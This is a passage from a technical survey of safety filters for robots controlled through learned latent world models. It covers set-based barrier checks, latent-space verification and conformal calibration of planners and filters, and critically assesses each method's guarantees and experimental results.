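The encoders also had information that a camera-based model lacks. They took the true state as input and were trained with exact derivatives and an expert that observed the full state. The theory covers only smooth encoders of the current state. Extending it to recurrent and discrete latents, such as those in Dreamer, remains an open problem.

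### Checking a whole set of states

Even a good encoder can produce a wrong latent if its input is slightly wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, therefore encode a set that contains every state consistent with the measurement error. They use zonotopes, which consist of a centre $c$ and several vectors $g_j$, each of which can shift a point by up to its full length in either direction. For a linear barrier $\phi(z)=w^\top z+b$, the lowest value over the set is

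$$\min_{z}\phi(z)=\phi(c)-\sum_j|w^\top g_j|.$$

If the barrier is 0.15 at the centre and two vectors can change it by up to 0.10 and 0.08, its lowest value is −0.03. A filter that checked only the centre would classify the latent as safe. To pass a zonotope through the encoder, the method replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line and an error band, so the result contains every possible latent.

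Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate. An encoder compressed its 16 state variables into eight latents, and three barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The quadrotor got through in all five scenarios with the set-based filter. It got through in one when the filter checked only the centre, and in two when the filter subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031 from every barrier.

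In 135 of 3,324 barrier evaluations (4.1%), the centre counted as safe but the full set did not. Wu and colleagues call these blind spots, although the true state may have been safe in some of them. The single fixed margin worked poorly because the gap between centre and set averaged 0.070 for vertical clearance but 0.006 for the swing. A separate fixed margin for each barrier might have done much better, since the largest vertical gap was only a third above its average, but they did not test this. They also tested only five scenarios, and the centre-only filter failed in the easiest one but passed a harder one.

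The safety proof doesn't apply to the trained model. It requires the allowance for prediction errors to exceed $L\gamma$, but the largest measured error was 2.46, so the allowance was too small for all three barriers, by between 0.67 and 2.33. The filter also used the quadrotor's known physics to calculate how each control input affects the barriers.

Measurement error and the fiber defect are separate problems, because a more accurate sensor would shrink the set of states consistent with the measurement but not the fiber. In the two-coordinate system, if a sensor puts $x_1$ between 0.45 and 0.55, the set-based value of the barrier $1-z$ is 0.45 however large $x_2$ is, because the encoder discards $x_2$.

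### Verifying a finite model of the latent

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, account for the discarded information in the dynamics. States that share a latent can lead to different next latents, so their model predicts a set:

$$g(z)=\{\,E(f(x)) : E(x)=z\,\},$$

where $f$ is the real system's unknown step function. If K and L in the corridor shared a latent, moving down from it would lead to either the exit or the hole, and the verification would fail.

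To learn these sets, Reed and colleagues add a variable to a Gaussian process to represent information missing from the latent. The predicted set covers all values of this variable and allows for regression error up to a bound. They then divide the latent space into cells and connect two cells whenever the system might move from one to the other. A model checker searches this graph for cells from which every path reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe cell.

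The method must also find every cell that contains the latent of an unsafe state. It encodes random samples from each unsafe region, takes the smallest convex shape around them and enlarges it to cover what the samples missed. This is efficient because the encoder is a special convex network, which also ensures that each fiber is in one piece. If a cell passes the check, the real system reaches the goal safely from every state that maps to that cell, with confidence at least $1-\delta$ ($\delta=10^{-5}$ in the experiments). This guarantee assumes a valid bound on how quickly the dynamics can change and enough data to learn an accurate model.

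The largest test compressed 26 variables (a robot's two coordinates and 24 distance readings) into a two-dimensional latent space. Building the graph took about 1.7 hours, and the method verified 48% of the latent space. In one cell near an obstacle, some states led to the goal and others to a collision, so the method correctly left that cell unverified. The test is easier than the number of variables suggests because the robot's position on a fixed map determines all 24 readings, so two latent dimensions can retain nearly all the information.

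Reed and colleagues note that the convexity requirement limits what the encoder can represent, and Mootz and colleagues point out that it does not help with an encoder that is already trained. The method also assumes a fully observed state and dynamics without noise. It verifies a fixed controller, whereas a shield must choose or correct actions, and how to use the finite model for that is still an open question.

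## Calibrating latent safety decisions on held-out data

The margins for prediction errors and hidden states depend on worst cases, which nobody can compute for a model learned from camera images. Calibration on held-out data instead measures how often the model is wrong, and the resulting guarantee allows a small, chosen probability of failure rather than none. In 2026, researchers used this approach to plan safe movements inside a latent model, to make a filter more cautious when its predictions fail, and to limit how often a filter accepts a dangerous action.

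### Error sets for a latent model

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, plan a robot's actions in a small latent space. In their tasks with safety constraints, the encoder turns each image into a latent $z_t$ of only 5 or 12 numbers. A single image doesn't show motion, so the state used for planning also includes the latest change:

$$s_t=[\,z_t,\ z_t-z_{t-1}\,].$$

A network $f$ predicts the next state from $s_t$ and the action $u_t$. Unlike Dreamer, the model never reconstructs images. During training, it predicts five steps ahead, and the loss compares these predictions with the encoded images. Another loss term pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the planner without safety constraints succeeded in 84% of runs with this model,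 compared with 25% with a model trained to predict single steps.

The prediction error is $e_t=s_{t+1}-f(s_t,u_t)$. Errors are usually larger in some directions than in others, so Nath and colleagues estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and score each error by

$$r=e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e.$$

Suppose errors are typically about 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. An error of 0.1 in the first coordinate alone has a score of 1, and so does an error of 0.01 in the second alone. The errors with a score of at most $q$ form an ellipsoid. With $q=9$, it extends 0.3 in the first direction and 0.03 in the second, whereas a ball containing it would extend at least 0.3 in both.

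Split conformal prediction sets $q$ from the scores of $n$ held-out transitions. If a plan has $T$ steps and is allowed to fail with probability $\delta$, each step gets a miss probability of $\delta/T$, so $q$ is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta/T)\rceil$-th smallest score. For $\delta=0.1$ and $T=20$, $\delta/T=0.005$. With 199 transitions, the rank is $200\cdot0.995=199$, so $q$ is the largest score. With 198 transitions, the rank is still $\lceil199\cdot0.995\rceil=199$, but there are only 198 scores, so the error set becomes infinite.

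The experiments used far more data than this, between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions per task, half to estimate $\Sigma$ and half to set $q$. However, it's unclear whether these data were held out. The main text calls them a held-out subset, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert recordings used to train the model. A network's errors are often smaller on its training data than on new data, which would make $q$ too small.

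### Planning with a tube of latents

Prediction errors add up over a plan. Suppose the latent is a single number, each action shifts it by a chosen amount, and each prediction can be off by up to 0.1. After five steps, the gap between the real latent and the planned one can be 0.5. If the controller corrects half of the gap at each step, the largest gap is $0.1\,(1+0.5+0.25+0.125+0.0625)\approx0.19$. If latents above 1 are unsafe, the planned latent can then go up to 0.81, instead of 0.5 without correction.

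The regions that can contain the real latent at each step form a tube around the plan. The planner chooses the plan and the corrections together, using a method called system level synthesis. It optimises matrices $\Phi_{k,j}$ that describe how an error at step $j$ shifts the latent at step $k$ once the controller has responded. If $\zeta_k$ is the planned latent and $w_j$ is a vector of length at most 1 that represents the error, then

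$$s_k=\zeta_k+\sum_{j<k}\Phi_{k,j}\,w_j.$$

For a safety constraint $g(s)\le0$, the planner requires

$$g(\zeta_k)+\sum_{j<k}\big\|\nabla g(\zeta_k)\,\Phi_{k,j}\big\|\le0.$$

If $g$ is linear, the sum is the most the errors can raise $g$, so the whole tube satisfies the constraint, not just the planned latent.

The tube must also stay within an in-domain region, an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration latents. This keeps the planner away from latents with unmeasured errors. But the region restricts only the latents, so it still allows an unusual action in a familiar latent. The detector that Seo and colleagues tested without the action as an input had the same weakness.

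### A calibrated obstacle classifier

The planner needs a constraint $g$ that separates safe latents from unsafe ones. Nath and colleagues render images of safe and unsafe configurations, label them with the simulator, and train a classifier $c(z)$ that should be positive for safe latents and negative for unsafe ones. They then calibrate the classifier on held-out images of violations. They give each image the score $\max\{0,c(z)\}$ and set the threshold $\eta$ to the conformal quantile of these scores. The planner treats a latent as safe only if $c(z)\ge\eta$.

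With 99 images of violations and a miss probability of 0.1, $\eta$ is the 90th smallest score. If the classifier wrongly gives 5 of the images a positive score, $\eta$ is zero and nothing changes. If it gets 20 wrong, $\eta$ is the 11th smallest of those positive scores, so the planner has to stay further from the boundary.

This calibration also detects some of the encoder's information loss. If a safe and an unsafe configuration share a latent and the classifier labels it safe, the unsafe image counts as a miss. Calibration measures how often violations go undetected, unlike the fiber defect, which measures the worst case of such sharing.

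The guarantee applies to a new violation drawn the same way as the calibration images, but a planner doesn't choose latents at random. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of the positions inside an obstacle and misses a narrow strip. A planner looking for a short route rejects every path through the other positions and may find the one through the strip. If it does, the classifier misses every violation the planner causes, even though its average miss rate is 5%.

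### The theorem and its gaps

Let $\mathcal R_k$ be the tube's region at step $k$. The theorem states that

$$\Pr\big(s_k\in\mathcal R_k\ \text{for all } k=0,\dots,T\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

and that the controller's actions stay within their own tube in the same event. The proof uses the union bound. Each of the $T$ errors falls outside its set with probability at most $\delta/T$, so all of them stay inside with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the tube covers every sequence of such errors.

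The theorem applies only to latents. The classifier connects them to physical violations, but the theorem doesn't account for the violations it misses. A separate calibration covers those misses for one image at a time, while a plan passes through many latents. A robot can therefore hit the obstacle even if its latent stays inside the tube.

The theorem also doesn't cover the error from linearising the model. The planner replaces the network $f$ with a linear approximation around the plan, and the appendix includes no term for the difference. The theorem assumes the controller is correct for the linear system, and the proof applies the result to the nonlinear one. For example, suppose the model squares a one-dimensional latent, the plan stays at 1, and the real latent may be 0.1 above the plan. The linear approximation has a slope of 2, so with a prediction error of up to 0.05 the tube ends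 at $1+0.2+0.05=1.25$, but the latent can reach $1.1^2+0.05=1.26$.

Earlier work by members of the same group discusses this error more openly. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) includes a term for linearised constraints in its equations but omits linearisation error from its implementation because the error was small in practice. Fang and Chou (2026), who wrote the solver that Nath and colleagues use, acknowledge in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* that they don't formally consider the error. They note that existing bounds could be added, but that this would make plans more conservative. The latent planner's classifier is linear in only one task, Cube. The safety constraint in that task has no linearisation error, but the dynamics still do.

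The most demanding assumption is that the errors during a run are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. As with the conformal shield, the calibration data come from controllers other than the one in use. The planner may also favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and even within the in-domain region, familiar latents may occur in different proportions than in the calibration data.

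Srinivasan and colleagues address this problem for robots that observe their state. They give more weight to calibration data near the planned state and prove that the coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\,d_i,$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and $d_i$ is how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when example $i$ and the new case swap places. Nobody can measure the $d_i$ directly, so they assume a limit on how quickly the error distribution changes from one state to another. In a simulated test, a quadcopter had to fly past a sphere surrounded by a region it had not trained in, where it accelerated downwards more strongly. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with their method and in 4 of 10 without a tube.

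The latent planner replans after every action, but its theorem covers only a single plan followed to the end. The earlier paper's theorem accounts for replanning by adding up the miss probabilities of the first steps of all the plans. A miss probability of 0.01 per step would guarantee only a 60% chance of no misses over 40 steps, and nothing after 100. The latent theorem also doesn't show that a safe plan will still exist at the next step.

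### Results on three simulated tasks

In Reacher, the second joint had to stay out of a range of angles in which the arm folds back on itself. In Cube, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres, and in Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. Nath and colleagues ran their planner and the latent reachability filter of Nakamura and colleagues from 35 random starts and goals per task. The percentages for the planner without a tube match 36 runs. The table shows how many runs stayed safe:

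| Task | Planner with tube | Same planner without tube | Reachability filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94.29% | 30.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69.44% | 37.14% | 54.29% |

The most informative comparison is with the planner that has no tube, because both versions use the same model, classifier and threshold. The tube raised safety by 64 percentage points in Cube and by 31 in Rope. It reduced task performance only slightly, since the robot reached its goal safely in 94% of Cube runs and 89% of Rope runs. Even so, 35 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

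The reachability filter's results are weaker evidence. Nath and colleagues trained the filter themselves, in their own latent space and with a threshold of zero, while Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on their real robot. In Cube, Nath and colleagues' version was no safer than having no filter, and in Rope it had more unsafe runs than the unfiltered planner. They attribute the collisions in Rope to a value function that failed to distinguish safe from unsafe states. The experiment doesn't show whether this failure is a limitation of the method or of this particular training run.

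The theorem doesn't explain the high safety rates either. Plans lasted 5 steps in Reacher and 10 in Cube and Rope. The calibration level was 0.1 in Reacher and Cube and 0.4 in Rope. If these levels are the values of $\delta$ for a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only 60% for a single Rope plan. If they are levels per step, the union bound guarantees nothing for a ten-step plan in Cube or Rope.

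Each decision took about 0.36 seconds in Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds in Rope. The recordings have 20 to 50 steps per second, so the planner was at least seven times too slow to keep up. The team tested two real robot arms with a rope, but only using the planner without safety constraints.

### Adjusting to prediction errors during a run

A threshold set before deployment stays the same if the floor becomes slippery. The filter of Cao and Bansal instead adapts to the distance between each predicted latent and the one inferred from the new image:

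$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|.$$

It then draws a ball around its next prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$, with a radius based on recent errors, and searches the ball for the lowest safety value:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q_{t+1}}V(z).$$

If $\bar V$ is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over. Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.4, the value falls by at most 0.15 per unit of distance, and the threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 1, the lowest possible value is 0.25 and the action passes. If large errors widen the radius to 2, the lowest possible value is 0.10 and the backup policy takes over.

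Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Its inventors, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for data whose distribution changes over time. The radius $q_t$ is the $(1-\alpha_t)$-quantile of past errors, and after each step the method updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$. A miss therefore lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the next ball, and every step without a miss raises it by 0.01. After five misses in a row from the start, $\alpha_t$ is zero and the radius is infinite.

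### A guarantee on the long-run average

The updates determine the average miss rate. Adding them up over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

The value of $\alpha_t$ can't fall below $-\lambda$, because a negative $\alpha_t$ makes the radius infinite, so no error can exceed it and $\alpha_t$ rises again. For a similar reason, $\alpha_t$ can't exceed $1+\lambda$. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, whatever the data are. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the published bound on the difference is $17/T$. Because $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the same argument shows that the miss rate can exceed the target by at most $5/T$, so at most 25 of the first 100 errors can exceed the radius.

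The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies only to the average over time. A method that used an infinite ball for four steps and an empty one for the fifth would also miss 20% of the time, without using any information about the model. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes long-run coverage as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. For a filter, the timing of the misses matters most. A robot could predict accurately in open space, miss several times just before a collision, and still meet the target.

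The step size $\lambda$ determines how fast the filter reacts. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) reports that shrinking the steps at a suitable rate preserves long-run coverage for fixed, bounded scores and lets the threshold settle if the data are independent draws from one distribution. But with very small steps, a filter would take longer to respond to a change such as a slippery floor.

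An infinite ball would include unsafe latents whatever the robot did, so Cao and Bansal limit the radius to a value $q_{\max}$. They calibrate it on whole recordings, like UNISafe's uncertainty threshold: with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the errors in a new recording exceed it. Their theorem combines the two parts:

$$\Pr\Big(\text{share of errors outside the ball}\le\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\tfrac{17}{T}\Big)\ge1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}.$$

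On their real robot, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are both 0.25. The theorem thus allows 45% of the errors to fall outside the ball even in a very long run, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The limit on the radius also makes exchangeability necessary again, because the new run must resemble the calibration recordings. This assumption fails in the situations the method is meant for, such as when a floor becomes slippery.

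The safety value can also be wrong even when the ball contains the actual next latent. The value function was trained in the faulty model, so its values are based on normal grip for the rest of the run. The ball allows for the error in the next prediction but not for similar errors at later steps. The search may also miss the lowest value in the ball because it uses gradient descent. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee.

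### A vase and a tomato

The method still worked well in several tests. In one, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which showed a failure. They compared their filter with the plain latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi, a method by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai that adjusts the threshold when successive safety values disagree.

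Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The team then created mismatches by changing the length of the model's time steps and by giving it images that were two or four steps old. With these mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it treated many ordinary situations as unfamiliar. The new filter finished the most runs and failed less often than the remaining two filters.

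A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed recorded actions to test whether each of four filters could prevent the failures without spoiling the successes. Each of the three conditions had 20 failed and 20 successful recordings, for a total of 480 runs across the filters. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the recorded action suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still worked, but the plain filter and ACoFi mostly didn't. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

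ACoFi does poorly because it compares the value network with itself. If that network was trained in an inaccurate model, its successive values can agree while both are too high. In the slippery-floor test, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. Comparing predictions with new images avoids this problem, but takes about 40 milliseconds per decision instead of 17 to 18. Because the recorded actions couldn't respond after the filter stepped in, the replays show whether a filter intervenes in time, but not whether the robot could then finish its task.

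### Calibrating on hazards

Both methods above calibrate the prediction errors, but a designer can also calibrate the filter's final decision. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, does this with labelled hazards, which are actions after which the backup policy can no longer prevent a failure. A classifier gives each pair of latent state and action a danger score, and the filter rejects the action if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$.

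The threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest score among $n$ held-out hazards, where $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$. If a new hazard is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score falls below $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. The experiments use 598 hazards and $\delta=0.02$, so $\tau$ is the 11th smallest score. This $\delta$ requires at least 49 hazards, because $k$ would be zero with fewer.

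A state is recoverable if the backup policy can take the system from it to a place where it stays safe. The theorem then limits the risk of one step:

$$\Pr(\text{the system leaves the recoverable states})\le\delta.$$

If the filter rejects an action in a recoverable state, the backup policy takes over and the system stays recoverable. The system can therefore become unrecoverable only if the filter accepts a hazard, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

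The first half of this argument depends on a backup policy that works. In the experiment, a ball braked on a flat floor and always came to rest without any later contact in 2,500 simulated checks. Braking would not help on the ice in the six-cell grid, however accurate the filter. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics.

The bound applies to a single step. Over the experiment's 60-step episodes, the union bound would reach 1.2 and so guarantee nothing. The calibration hazards also come from random actions, not from a planner. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave an extension to planned actions for future work.

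### The overlap of a latent

Calibration limits missed hazards for any encoder, but a poor encoder may force the filter to refuse many safe actions. To measure this, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian divide the latents and actions into cells of similar pairs. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 100 safe actions and 22 hazards fall into four cells:

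| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | accept |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | refuse |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | refuse |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | accept |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells 2 and 3 to avoid accepting any hazards, which means also refusing their 45 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so the minimum share of safe actions it must refuse is 45%, which equals the overlap. The same argument works for any number of cells, because the filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard and can accept the rest.

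The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but its absolute value depends on the cells. It is 100% if all actions share one cell and at least one is a hazard, and zero if every action has its own cell. In the example, two hazards in cell 2 account for 30 of the 45 percentage points, so a filter allowed to miss them would refuse only 15% of the safe actions. A trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell, so the minimum doesn't apply to it. The fiber defect can't rank encoders on these safe-or-hazard labels, because it is 1 whenever a safe and an unsafe state share a latent.

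### Three ways to train the encoder

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used the overlap to compare three existing designs. The first adds a safety classifier to the planner's latent and leaves the world model unchanged. The second trains the world model on safety labels as well as predictions. The third trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. Each encoder receives two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block.

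They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, with an action that is safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. An encoder that drops the block can't tell the two scenes apart. All three filters use the same calibration level, 0.02:

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
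| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs decided correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent hardly changed when the block moved, although the block was clearly visible in the images. Its filter still met the calibration target for the overall miss rate, because most hazards involve the walls, and the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict those. But it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, more than seven times the target.

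With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a contact fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters reduced that share further, to 4% and 1%, but mostly because they stopped the ball before it had moved far. They left the planner stuck in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder.

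The share of refused actions also depends on the classifier. The same small classifier refused 26% of the safe actions when given the true state, including the block's position, and 16% when given the safety encoder's output, although the true state contains all the relevant information. The safety encoder's advantage is largest when few misses are allowed. At a level of 0.002, its filter refused 28% of the safe actions, compared with 67% for the filter using the planner's latent, but at 0.2 all three filters refused about 4%.

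The designs differ in more than their use of safety labels. The safety encoder has a different network architecture, compresses the images and motion readings into 20 numbers instead of 192, and learns to predict braking time. The team trained each of the other two encoders only once and used a single fixed weight for the safety labels in the jointly trained model. A larger weight might have made that model keep information about the block too.
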